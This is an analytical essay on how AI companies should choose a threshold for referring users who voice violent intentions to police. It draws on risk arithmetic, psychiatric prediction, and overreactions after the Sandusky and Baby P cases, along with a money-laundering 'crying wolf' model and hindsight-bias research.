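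The example shows that a good threshold will regularly leave a flagged attacker unreported, so such a case is not enough to prove that the threshold was too high, although people commonly infer this. The example doesn't vindicate OpenAI, because the shooter's account may have stood out from the others in ways that these six did not, and OpenAI's real threshold may have been far stricter than threshold A.

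### The last account matters, not the average

The 2% is an average over all 200 accounts, but the company has to decide about them one at a time. The average is therefore the wrong number to compare with t. Although it is five times the required 0.4%, it doesn't show that the company should refer many more people.

Suppose reviewers rank the 200 accounts by risk. The first 20 have an average risk of 10%, so they are likely to include two attackers. The next 80 average 1.75%, which adds 1.4 expected attackers, and the last 100 average 0.6%, which adds 0.6 and brings the total to four. The 200th account has a risk of about 0.4%, and the 201st has slightly less. The company has stopped in the right place, even though the average risk across the 200 accounts is 2%, much higher than t.

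The same confusion can make a bad expansion look harmless. If the company also refers 100 accounts with a risk of 0.1% each, the positive predictive value falls only to about 1.4%, still well above t. But the additional referrals do 25 units of good and almost 100 units of harm. A company that reports only its average could add many more such cases before that average fell below t.

A referral may also be more or less likely to help in borderline cases. The best evidence comes from psychiatric hospitals. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. Some doctors hospitalize more readily than others, and chance largely determines which doctor a patient gets, so the researchers could estimate how hospitalization affected patients on whom doctors would have disagreed.

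Hospitalization seems to have made the patients more dangerous. Over the next three months, it raised the probability of a violent crime charge by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%. It raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point, from a base of 1.1%. The patients' earnings and employment fell, and more of them ended up in homeless shelters, which may be part of the reason.

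These results don't apply to patients whom every doctor would have hospitalized, and they may not apply to police referrals either. A visit from an officer is usually shorter than a hospital stay, and most of the violent crimes were presumably much less serious than a mass killing. Still, police who respond to a referral may take the person to a hospital for this kind of evaluation. If a referral makes borderline users more likely to attack, q is negative for them, and referring them can't be justified however large B is.

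### How many people who make threats go on to attack?

Applying the rule requires an estimate of p, but the figures people quote after an attack usually measure something else. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told someone beforehand that they intended to do harm, which researchers call leakage. Among the 13 who attacked primary and secondary schools, 12 had done so.

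The database contains only killers, so it can't show what share of people who make such threats go on to kill. That share can be very different from the share of killers who made threats beforehand. In the invented example, 10 of the 20 future attackers (50%) write something that brings them to human review, but those 10 are only 0.1% of the 10,000 people who reach it.

Even the 46.5% overstates what a monitor could use. More than half of the 79 had threatened violence only in general terms, and just 35, about a fifth of all the shooters, had specifically threatened a shooting. A rule that required a specific threat would therefore have missed most shooters, even if someone had reported every such threat. Most of the 79 had spoken to someone in person, and only ten had leaked their plans online.

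Some warnings also come too late. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, identifies only one post by the gunman as leakage, and he published it about a minute before the attack.

Hindsight may also have affected the count. The people who coded the cases knew that everyone in the database had become a killer, which could make a vague remark look like a threat. But some shooters may have made threats that never became public, so the true share could be higher. Nobody knows how people's remarks to a chatbot compare with what they tell friends and coworkers.

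Peterson and colleagues argue that threat assessment focused on specific threats may miss opportunities to intervene. They have a good point, and OpenAI's flexible criteria are a step toward looking beyond specific threats. But among people who never attack anyone, general talk of violence must be far more common than specific threats, and we can't tell from the study's data how much more common.

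Psychiatrists have the opposite kind of evidence, because they can start with a whole group of people and count how many kill. The review *Schizophrenia and Violence* pooled five studies and found that the risk of committing homicide was 0.3% among people with schizophrenia and other psychoses, compared with 0.02% in the general population. People with these diagnoses had almost twenty times the odds of committing homicide, an unusually strong association. Yet about 997 in 1,000 of them killed nobody, and people without such a diagnosis committed more than nine tenths of the homicides in those studies.

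Killings of strangers are much rarer. Nielssen, Bourget and colleagues (2009) combined seven studies in *Homicide of Strangers by People with a Psychotic Illness* and estimated one such killing by a person with psychosis per 14.3 million people per year. If 0.5% of the population has schizophrenia, that is about one per 70,000 patients per year.

The number of patients doctors would have to detain to prevent one of these killings depends on how accurately they can identify dangerous patients. George Szmukler, a British psychiatrist, criticized calculations that assumed a test could identify 90% of violent patients and clear 90% of the others. He called such a test "wildly unrealistic" and suggested that 52% and 68% were closer to reality.

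If his more realistic figures applied to 70,000 patients, doctors would detain about 22,400 harmless people for a roughly even chance of also detaining the one who would kill a stranger. That comes to about 43,000 detentions for each killing prevented, assuming that detention always works. Even with the unrealistic test, the number would be almost 8,000. These figures are only rough illustrations, because a test for serious violence in general might be better or worse at predicting the killing of a stranger.

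The calculation also assumes that treatment has little effect on serious violence, a weakness Szmukler acknowledges. If clinics already prevent many killings, counting the killings that still happen underestimates how dangerous some patients would be without care. A company that looks at how few of its referred users attack anyone faces the same problem, because the referrals may have prevented attacks.

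A chat log could be better evidence than a diagnosis, because someone who describes whom he wants to shoot, and how, has revealed something about his intentions, whereas hundreds of thousands of peaceful people have schizophrenia. So a detailed threat is probably easier to judge than the psychiatric figures suggest, though they are a better guide to vague threats.

No threshold can flag a person who is never assessed. Nielssen and colleagues found that 27 of 42 people with psychosis who had killed strangers had never received antipsychotic medication. Most were unknown to mental health services, so no clinician could assess them, much as no reviewer sees half of the attackers in the invented example. Nielssen and colleagues recommend earlier treatment and better care for everyone with psychosis instead of trying to predict which patient will kill.

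### Disagreements about costs

The threshold of 0.4% depends on invented values, and other reasonable values give very different thresholds. In the table, a needless referral always counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Harm of an attack (B) | Chance that a referral prevents it (q) | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% |

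The first row may undervalue human life. If an attack kills eight people, as in Tumbler Ridge, a value of 1,000 makes each death equivalent to 125 needless referrals. Many people would accept far more police visits than that to save a life. With B at 10,000 and q at 25%, referring all 9,800 of the remaining accounts in the example would be better than referring none. Referring the six attackers would be worth 15,000 needless referrals, and only 9,794 would be made. So two people can agree on every fact about the June account and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have reported it.

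One way to find out what people value is to ask them to choose. Lehner and Yeo describe such questions for cancer screening: would you accept one diagnosis missed because of AI in return for three cancers found because of it? If not, how about four? A company could ask how many harmless people the police should be willing to visit to prevent one attack. An answer of 1,000 would give the ratio in the first row. The company would have to ask before an attack, and include people who might be visited as well as people who might be victims.

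Asking after the catastrophe would give a different answer, and not obviously a better one. Szmukler and Rose, in *Risk Assessment in Mental Health Care*, argue that the amount of serious violence by people with mental illness cannot by itself explain why risk assessment has become so important. They think "moral outrage" after certain tragedies plays a large part. Outrage can draw attention to a neglected harm, but it can also lead people to give one kind of death much more weight than another that is just as bad.

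The harm done by a needless referral is hard to estimate because it grows with the number of referrals. Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, points out that police would have to investigate each case to supply the context that the company lacks. Police already struggle with the volume of digital evidence, and officers who are checking on a novelist can't follow up a real threat at the same time.

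Diab, a Canadian law professor, also worries about users whom nobody refers to the police. People use chatbots to work through difficult emotions, and they may stop if they think a conversation could bring the police. This harm is hard to include in C because it comes from the company's whole policy and falls on millions of people. It could also make the monitor less effective, since users who are planning an attack may be among those who stop talking. But some referrals of people who would never have attacked anyone are still useful. An officer might find someone who is suicidal and get them help, which would reduce the average harm of these referrals.

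The chance that a referral prevents an attack is the hardest value to estimate, even for a single case that seems to have gone well. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He had noted the places she often went and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He lost his job, pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation.

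The referral seems clearly justified, given what he wrote. But his lawyer said he didn't own any guns, and nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, so the arrest may or may not have saved the woman's life. OpenAI could make hundreds of such referrals and still not know how many killings they had prevented.

The choice of threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Lehner and Yeo describe an invented case in which an AI system more than doubles the value of a clinic's diagnoses but leaves the clinic worse off, because reviews uncover 80% of the cancers that the AI caused doctors to miss and only 1% of those it helped them find. An AI company is in a similar position. It can be sued over an attack by someone it failed to report, while nobody sees an attack that it prevented, and false alarms mostly burden the harmless people whom the police question. A company that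 has just been through a scandal could therefore set its threshold too low for the public's good. One that has never had a scandal may set it too high, because reviewing and referring cases costs money and the danger seems remote.

Some people reject the whole calculation because they think privacy is a right, and that a company may not hand over someone's private conversations merely because the total benefit would be greater. This objection is hard to dismiss because t falls toward zero as B grows, so a sufficiently terrible attack would justify sending the police to people who almost certainly have nothing to do with one. In criminal law, by contrast, American police generally need probable cause to search a home, however serious the suspected crime.

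A defender of the rule can reply that rights have exceptions. Even therapists, whose profession depends on confidentiality, may have to break it to protect someone from a violent patient. And potential victims have a right to life, which a company also affects by staying silent. Most people who take privacy seriously would probably accept a referral for the man in Florida.

A company could combine the two views by requiring some minimum of evidence about the particular person, such as a stated wish to hurt someone real, and applying the rule only to users who meet it. No user would then be referred just for belonging to a group with a slightly higher risk. But the company would knowingly leave some attackers unreported, and it would have to defend that choice to their victims' families.

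## What happens when a threshold is lowered to catch the case that was missed?

In the invented year of monitoring, employees read the messages of six future attackers and did not refer their accounts. Suppose one of the six then kills several people, the press finds out, and the company lowers its threshold enough to include that person's account. Under the new threshold, B, the company refers 2,000 accounts a year instead of 200, and these include seven future attackers instead of four.

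The company can now truthfully say that it would have reported the killer. But the change adds 1,800 referrals, and only three of them (about 0.17%) involve attackers. The table gives the results in the same units as before, with 1 unit of harm for a needless referral and 1,000 for an attack.

| | Threshold A | Marginal referrals | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
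| Future attackers among them | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Positive predictive value | 2% | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| Net good if every referral of an attacker prevents the attack | 3,804 | 1,203 | 5,007 |
| Net good if one in four does | 804 | -1,047 | -243 |

If the police stop every attacker they hear about, t is about 0.1% under the decision rule, and the marginal referrals are worth making on average, though the last of them may fall below t. If the police stop only one attacker in four, t is about 0.4%, and the marginal referrals do so much harm that the company would do better to refer nobody. The break-even point is a success rate of about 60%.

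Someone who thinks the police would stop nearly every reported attacker therefore had a good argument for threshold B before the killing. But a person who puts the chance at one in four needs a reason to change that estimate, and the killing doesn't provide one, because the user was never reported.

The success rate may also fall as referrals increase, because officers who receive ten times as many have less time for each. Under threshold A, the police prevent one attack a year on average. If the extra work cut their success rate from one in four to one in seven, they would still prevent only one a year under threshold B. If the rate fell below one in seven, more people would die under threshold B than under threshold A.

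Under threshold B, employees also reviewed three attackers and did not refer them. The company can expect another headline of the same kind and more pressure to lower the threshold again.

### Fitting a rule to one case

A statistical model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it picks up accidental features and does badly on new data. A rule written after a tragedy can have the same problem because it is fitted to a single case.

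Suppose the fired man does attack his former manager. The company could start referring anyone who writes about killing a boss and asks when offices empty out. This rule would have caught him but may never catch anyone else, because the next attacker may write about a school or a church. The company could instead lower its general threshold until his messages qualify, and refer everyone whose messages looked equally worrying. Both rules were designed to catch him, so the fact that they would have done so is no evidence that either works. Likewise, OpenAI's claim that its changed criteria would catch the account it banned in June 2025 is no evidence that those criteria work.

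Setting the threshold to catch the one missed case resembles overfitting, because a file's place in the ranking is partly luck. Another reviewer, or the same one on a different day, might have rated the fired man's conversation somewhat higher or lower, so that one rating is a poor guide to where the threshold should be. The comparison isn't exact, because models that overfit badly usually have many adjustable parts and a threshold has only one.

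The company could instead try to improve its monitor, perhaps by having reviewers read whole conversations or by linking a banned user's new account to the old one. If the 200 riskiest accounts then included seven attackers rather than four, the company would refer no more people than before, and even with a success rate of one in four it would do 1,557 units of good instead of 804. A tragedy can suggest a new sign to look for, but the company has to test that sign on other files to find out whether it separates attackers from harmless users.

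### Doctors after one bad case

Doctors often have to decide how much one bad outcome should change their practice. Warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, prevents many strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, 2006) examined 530 Ontario doctors who each had a patient go to the hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin. For each doctor, the study compared another patient treated in the 90 days before the bleed with one treated in the 90 days after, adjusting for the patients' risks of stroke and bleeding.

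The odds that a patient got warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed. For a doctor who had been prescribing it to half of such patients, that would mean a fall to about 44%. The margin of error only just excludes no effect. The doctors did not significantly change their prescribing of ACE inhibitors, an unrelated heart medicine, so they had not become wary of drugs in general. The drop was larger among patients treated later after the bleed, which makes a brief shock an unlikely explanation. One bleed adds very little to what is already known about warfarin, yet it seems to have made doctors less likely to prescribe it to later patients.

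Choudhry found no significant change after the opposite misfortune, a stroke in a patient who was not taking warfarin. An AI company's failure to refer an attacker to the police is more like failing to prescribe the drug, so the study suggests that a miss might change very little. The cases may differ because a stroke seems to be caused by the disease, whereas the press reported that people at OpenAI had discussed calling the police and decided not to.

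Obstetricians seem to overreact to complications by switching to the other delivery method for their next patient. In The Conversation, the health economist Manasvini Singh describes a 2021 study in *Science* that used records of more than 86,000 deliveries at two hospitals over 21 years. When a vaginal delivery had complications, the doctor was up to 3.6% more likely to perform a cesarean on the next patient. When a cesarean had complications, the next patient was up to 3.4% more likely to deliver vaginally. Singh estimates that this leads to about 23 potentially inappropriate cesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries per hospital per year.

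The effect disappeared after the next patient, according to *You're Only as Good as Your Last Case*, a summary by ACSH, an American science advocacy group. If the doctors had been learning from experience, it should have lasted. Switching methods after a complication may also have led to deaths, since Singh found that mothers or babies were more likely to die after these switches than when a doctor switched without a prior complication.

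Singh thinks that changing course after a bad result can be right. A doctor who misses a diagnosis and then orders more tests may have been ordering too few. Similarly, a company whose threshold was much too high could improve it by overreacting, although it would need evidence from other cases to know that the new threshold was better.

### Pennsylvania after the Sandusky case

Institutions can change their practice far more than individual doctors do, partly because legislators can change it for them. In 2012 a jury convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach at Penn State University, of sexually abusing boys over 15 years. The public learned at the trial that more than a decade earlier, a fellow coach had told his superiors he saw Sandusky molesting a boy in a shower. Pennsylvania responded with laws that broadened the definition of abuse, required many more people to report it,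 and raised the maximum penalty for failing to report it to ten years in prison.

An eyewitness account of a child being molested is far above any sensible threshold for calling the authorities. The harsher penalties at least addressed officials who stayed silent about such clear abuse, but the broader definition of abuse mainly brought in cases less clear than Sandusky's.

An investigation by ProPublica and NBC News found that nearly 200,000 children were reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect from 2015 to 2019, 72% more than in the previous five years. Caseworkers dismissed about nine in ten of these allegations. They also identified 6,000 more children who might have been harmed than in the previous five years, or about 7% of the roughly 84,000 additional children reported.

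The figures for sexual abuse, which had prompted the laws, are much worse:

| | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated as possible victims of sexual abuse | 29,766 | 42,366 |
| Children whose abuse caseworkers confirmed | 10,410 | 10,399 |

Pennsylvania investigated 12,600 more children and confirmed 11 fewer victims. If the laws were exposing large numbers of hidden victims, one would expect the number of confirmed victims to rise. Some of the new reports may still have exposed real abuse, because the amount of abuse may have fallen for other reasons or caseworkers may have missed more of it.

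News-Aegis' *Questions remain about effectiveness of legal reforms following Sandusky sexual abuse scandal* reports that annual allegations of child abuse in Pennsylvania rose from 24,615 in 2010 to 40,590 in 2015, while spending on investigations rose by 6%. The state's auditor general found that caseworkers failed to answer 41,990 calls to the abuse hotline in 2015, or 22% of the total, according to Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017). Nobody knows how many of those calls were about a child in serious danger. The state later hired more staff and upgraded the call center.

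Some callers knew they were adding to the problem. Haven Evans, who worked at the hotline in 2015, told ProPublica that many professionals admitted they were calling because of the new penalties and wanted to "cover their butt".

Deaths and near-deaths from abuse rose from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021. Critics of the laws say the large increase in reports made it harder to find the children in most danger. They may be right, but these numbers are weak evidence because the rise has other possible causes. WESA (2019), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that a state study attributed an early part of the rise partly to the broader legal definition of abuse. Officials also cite more careful recording and the fentanyl epidemic.

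Todd Stephens, a Republican legislator who helped write the laws, says the 6,000 children are getting help they might not otherwise have had. If he is right, the laws have done a lot of good. But a caseworker's finding means only that harm was more likely than not. A judge may later reject it, and it does not show that the child was better off afterwards. The figures also don't show how many of the 6,000 Pennsylvania would have found under the old laws. A 2017 study of states that require every adult to report, also described by ProPublica, found more unfounded reports and no additional confirmed cases.

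The investigations also did harm that the confirmation rate does not measure. Mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut told the sociologist Kelley Fong that they avoided seeking public assistance because someone might report them. Black children made up 42% of Philadelphia's children but were the subject of about 66% of reports, so the burden of false alarms was uneven.

### England after the death of Baby P

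Something similar happened in England, but there the additional cases seem to have been much stronger. Peter Connelly, a toddler the newspapers called Baby P, died of abuse in London in 2007 although the authorities had been in contact with his family. After officials published the summary of a review into his case in November 2008, local authorities began applying to the family courts far more often for care orders, which give them parental responsibility for a child.

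Applications rose 61.6%, from 6,323 in the year to March 2008 to 10,218 four years later, according to *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012). The researchers worked for Cafcass, the agency that represents children in these cases, and surveyed its guardians, experienced social workers who scrutinize each application on the child's behalf. The guardians assessed cases from three weeks in November 2011, and the researchers compared their answers with those from a similar survey covering November 2008.

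| Guardians' view of the application | November 2008 | November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The timing was right | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| It came too late | 43.9% | 28.8% |
| It came too early | 2.4% | 4.1% |

Guardians thought that more than a quarter of the 2011 applications should have come sooner, and that in 85.4% of cases there was no alternative to going to court. If local authorities had simply panicked, guardians should instead have seen many premature applications. In the earlier survey, most guardians said that local authorities had started acting on cases that already met the legal threshold, rather than lowering it. Many of these cases involved families the authorities had known for years. The guardians saw the increase as mainly corrective, which suggests that practice before 2008 had been too slow.

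One reason for caution is that only about a fifth of the guardians approached for the first survey replied, compared with 82% for the second. Another is that the guardians knew about Peter Connelly, and his death may have lowered their own threshold for going to court. According to The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar*, Cafcass itself had acknowledged in 2009 that some social workers were referring "lower level concerns" for fear of underreacting.

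Cafcass's chief executive, Anthony Douglas, later made a stronger claim than the survey did. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* quotes him calling the rise "evidence that more children are being protected". The number of applications shows only that local authorities acted more often. To know whether more children were safe, one would have to track what happened to the children in these cases and to similar children whom the authorities left at home.

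The marginal cases in England came largely from social workers who knew the families, while many of those in Pennsylvania came from people who feared prosecution. This difference may help an AI company decide where to look for misses. According to Diab, OpenAI agreed to reexamine past cases under its new protocols, which is similar to what the English authorities did. Reviewers would start with accounts that had already worried someone, whereas lowering the flagging threshold for all users would bring in many people the company knows very little about.

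### When reports stop carrying information

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models how penalties for misses can make reports useless. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. A bank may be fined heavily for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but it pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts cites AmSouth Bank, which was fined $50 million, and Riggs Bank, which was fined $25 million.

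A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of those and in 10% of legal ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of laundering is about 8.3% for a transfer with the sign and 0.11% for one without it. Let β be this probability, I the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank hasn't reported, F the fine and c the cost of filing a report. It then pays the bank to report whenever

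βIF > c

If I is 10% and a report costs $100, a fine above $12,000 is enough to make the bank report the transfers with the warning sign. Investigators then learn from each report that the chance of laundering is 8.3% rather than 1%. But once the fine exceeds about $890,000, the bank also gains by reporting the transfers without the sign. It protects itself by reporting everything, so investigators can no longer tell which transfers had the sign. A reported transfer then has a 1% chance of being laundering, which is what they would have assumed with no reports at all.

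Oddly, the model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators look harder for a more harmful crime, so a bank that stays silent is already more likely to be caught. Takáts also suggests charging banks a small fee for each report, so that they bear some of the cost of false alarms.

Takáts found that American fines and reports both rose while prosecutions for laundering fell, even though estimated laundering stayed stable. This fits the model, but prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In Italy, however, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Moderate pressure on a bank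 that reports too little may therefore help. The model allows for this, since the bank in the example would report nothing if there were no fine.

Lawsuits over unreported attackers put AI companies in much the same position as the banks Takáts describes, and hindsight makes the pressure worse. Takáts assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. Takáts also notes that regulators officially punish banks for poor procedures, but in practice judge those procedures by whether the bank reported what later looked suspicious.

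But Takáts also assumes that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows. An AI company could send the whole conversation, along with its reviewers' reasons for concern. Someone would still have to read every referral, but the police could then put the most alarming cases first, and many weak referrals would dilute the strong ones less.

### Should the law require AI companies to report?

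After Tumbler Ridge, many Canadians argued that a private company should not decide alone which threats the police hear about. Giansante points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that banks must report suspected money laundering and that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. AI companies set their own thresholds, and Giansante argues that their incentives will favor inaction if they face no consequences for a bad one. The dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI are a kind of consequence, but they come years late and only after someone has died.

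This is a good argument for a public threshold, but not necessarily for a low one. Security Boulevard's opinion piece *When AI Knows Something is Wrong, But No One is Accountable* argues that whether anyone reports a dangerous user may depend on which chatbot the user chooses. It calls for common standards and outside oversight, but would allow routine reports only of conduct that is clearly criminal or tied to imminent, credible harm. OpenAI's reviewers could have dismissed the June account under that standard too.

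Diab opposes a legal duty to report and thinks the comparison with banks and doctors fails. They detect signs of a possible crime, whereas an AI company has to predict what someone will do from fragments of conversation, knowing little about the person's life. Diab expects that companies with such a duty would protect themselves by reporting anything ambiguous, which would further burden police and chill private conversations. The callers in Pennsylvania who wanted to protect themselves make this prediction more believable.

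A law that fined companies only for misses would recreate the over-reporting Takáts described. A law could instead require companies to publish their criteria, have trained people review serious flags, and let an auditor sample both referred and dismissed cases. A company could then be penalized for sending the police thousands of weak cases as well as for dismissing a strong one. The auditors would have to avoid judging the procedure by the one case that went wrong, as the bank regulators did.

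Some people have proposed that companies report to an independent body of threat assessment experts instead of to the police. Canadian banks already report to a similar body, a financial intelligence center that decides what to pass on. In the invented example, such a body might receive the 2,000 accounts under threshold B, check them against police records, and forward the most worrying 200. If the records helped it include all seven attackers in that group, the police would get the benefit of the lower threshold without the extra work. Nobody knows whether it could do this well, and it might miss an attacker whom the threshold had caught.

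Diab grants that an intermediary could reduce overreporting and make decisions more accountable, but objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. OpenAI already scans conversations, so the intermediary would not create that problem, though a law might make the scanning harder to stop. The objection about missing context is easier to answer, because a public body could see records that a company should not, such as what the police already knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But it would also look up the records of nearly 2,000 harmless people, some of whom would reasonably object.

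Diab prefers voluntary standards, which governments would negotiate with each company, with help from police and mental health experts. These standards are quicker to change than a law if they turn out badly. But a company can also abandon them, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was following them unless it agreed to publish its figures.

### A disputed arrest in Brazil

A single referral led to an arrest in Brazil in June 2026. According to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a 36-year-old farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. Police describe the messages as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. In one, he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and the boy, but that the person refused because a child was involved.

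OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police received the case from the justice ministry and arrested him three days later, on June 19. They hurried because they believed he meant to kill his son before the 20th. At his home they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which they thought might mean he was suicidal. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said everything the company had told them was corroborated.

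The farmer denies that he intended to hurt his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and took no steps to carry anything out. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone begins to carry it out. The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, following delays in the investigation. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him, and police were still waiting for tests on the bottles and searching his phone for evidence that he had contacted a hired killer. He has to wear an electronic monitor and may not contact his son or the boy's mother.

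The items the police found can support either account. A rope and some unlabeled bottles look sinister to officers who have just read messages about murder and suicide, but you might also find them on a farm. The tests may show what was in the bottles, but not what he meant to do with them.

InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries the same BBC report, says that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and would not explain why. Omitting the replies left the police with the kind of thin report that Takáts worried about. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, said that the whole conversation is needed to tell whether the chatbot was responding to him or steering him. The replies would help his defense if ChatGPT had drawn him into a dark fantasy, and help the police if he had ignored its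 attempts to calm him down.

OpenAI has nevertheless treated the case as a success. Rijo noted that OpenAI linked to a news report about this arrest when it announced that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The police have not yet established whether there was a plot.

The decision to refer him can be judged without waiting for the test results. The messages concerned an identifiable child, which Fernandes thinks may explain why the company acted, and they mentioned an attempt to hire a killer. Even if there was only a one-in-ten chance that he was serious, few people would want a company to keep such messages to itself. It would be outcome bias to conclude that OpenAI should have stayed silent just because the investigation cleared him, or to call the referral wise just because the tests found poison.

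How long the police held him is a separate question, but it affects how much harm a lower threshold does. In the invented example, a needless referral counts as 1 unit of harm, which is about right for an awkward doorstep conversation but far too little for 54 days in a cell. Suppose one in every hundred harmless people among the marginal referrals were locked up for weeks, and each detention did 100 units of harm. Those 18 or so detentions would turn threshold B's gain of 1,203 units into a loss, even if the police stopped every attacker they heard about.

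## When is a tragedy evidence that the threshold was wrong?

After a killing, everyone who criticizes the decision not to call the police knows that someone died, so the company can accuse all of them of hindsight bias, even those who are right. But a death can be evidence that the decision was bad, because bad decisions end badly more often than good ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the critic knows about the case and how often a sensible threshold would have led to the same outcome.

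### What an outcome can reveal

Baron and Hershey found that students graded decisions by their results, but also explained when this is reasonable. A decision-maker often knows things that nobody else does, which Baron and Hershey call Actor Information. Someone who judges the decision later can't see this information directly. The outcome may be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, even though it could not have helped them decide.

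In an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb, nurses read about a colleague who left a patient's bed rail down. Their estimates of how likely a fall had been depended on whether the patient then fell out of bed. This may have been hindsight bias, but it may also have been a sensible inference. A fall suggests that the patient was not alert or was sleeping fitfully, which the colleague could have noticed but the readers could not.

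Most people who judge OpenAI's June decision have only a few phrases from news reports and legal complaints, whereas the reviewers had the messages. The attack makes it more likely that the messages were worse than those phrases suggest. Baron and Hershey think outcomes are most useful when a judge has little other information, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead people about what it knew. Any company facing dozens of lawsuits has a motive to make the messages it reviewed sound less alarming than they were. Once the chats are public, people can judge them directly, and the attack adds much less information.

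We can't tell from an outcome how a decision-maker valued the possible results. The deaths in Tumbler Ridge, for example, don't show how many needless police visits OpenAI was willing to accept to prevent one attack, and the right threshold depends partly on that number.

Baron and Hershey describe a second proper use of outcomes, which is to improve later decisions of the same kind. If you draw a red card from a deck of unknown composition, you learn something about the rest of the deck, but with an ordinary deck you learn nothing new because you already know that half the cards are red. A company that reviews thousands of violent conversations is drawing from an unknown deck. Each outcome it learns about should slightly change its estimate of how dangerous such users are, even if the earlier decision was reasonable.

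In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron returned to the question of when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome, and criticized other researchers for calling such judgments biased without showing that they were. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that the criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary form of this fallacy is to conclude "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet". A wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since someone may have washed a car, but it usually makes rain more likely. Similarly, a bad outcome usually makes it more likely that the decision was bad, but doesn't prove it.

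### Hedden's defense of hindsight

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is rational. Suppose a critic wants to know how strongly the reviewers' evidence in June supported the hypothesis H, that the user would attack someone. Let S be the degree of support, from 0 to 1. The critic doesn't know S but has some expectation of it, E(S). On one of Hedden's definitions, the critic shows hindsight bias if

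E(S | H) > E(S)

Learning that the attack happened raises the critic's estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to it. Hedden gives two reasons why the estimate should often rise.

First, critics seldom have all the evidence. A therapist who has met a patient, or a railroad employee who has worked on a stretch of track for years, has seen things that a short summary can't convey. The evidence a critic hasn't seen is more likely to have pointed toward what happened than away from it, unless evidence is generally misleading, and Hedden thinks nobody can seriously believe that. This is close to Baron and Hershey's point about Actor Information.

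The second reason applies even to a critic who has the whole file, because people can be unsure what a body of evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst has no idea which version is right, and then learns that an exposed person got the cancer. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should be 99.9% confident in the first version. The outcome is therefore evidence about what the original data supported.

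A flagged conversation is much like the analyst's data, since there is no agreed formula for turning violent messages into a probability. Someone who reads the fired man's chats and finds a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk equally plausible should be about 99% sure of the 10% figure after he attacks his manager.

Few files warrant such even starting odds, however. In the invented year of monitoring, reviewers under threshold A read 9,800 accounts that they did not refer, and six of them belonged to future attackers. Suppose ten of the 9,800 were mistakes, meaning that a careful reader would have seen a 10% risk. On average, one of those ten users attacks someone, and the other five attackers come from the 9,790 accounts that reviewers judged correctly. An unreferred account picked at random has about a 0.1% chance of being one of the mistakes. If its user went on to attack someone, that chance rises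 to one in six, or about 17%.

So an attack makes it more than 160 times as likely that the reviewer got that file wrong, which is an excellent reason to read it. But in five cases out of six, an unbiased reader should conclude that the reviewer made no mistake.

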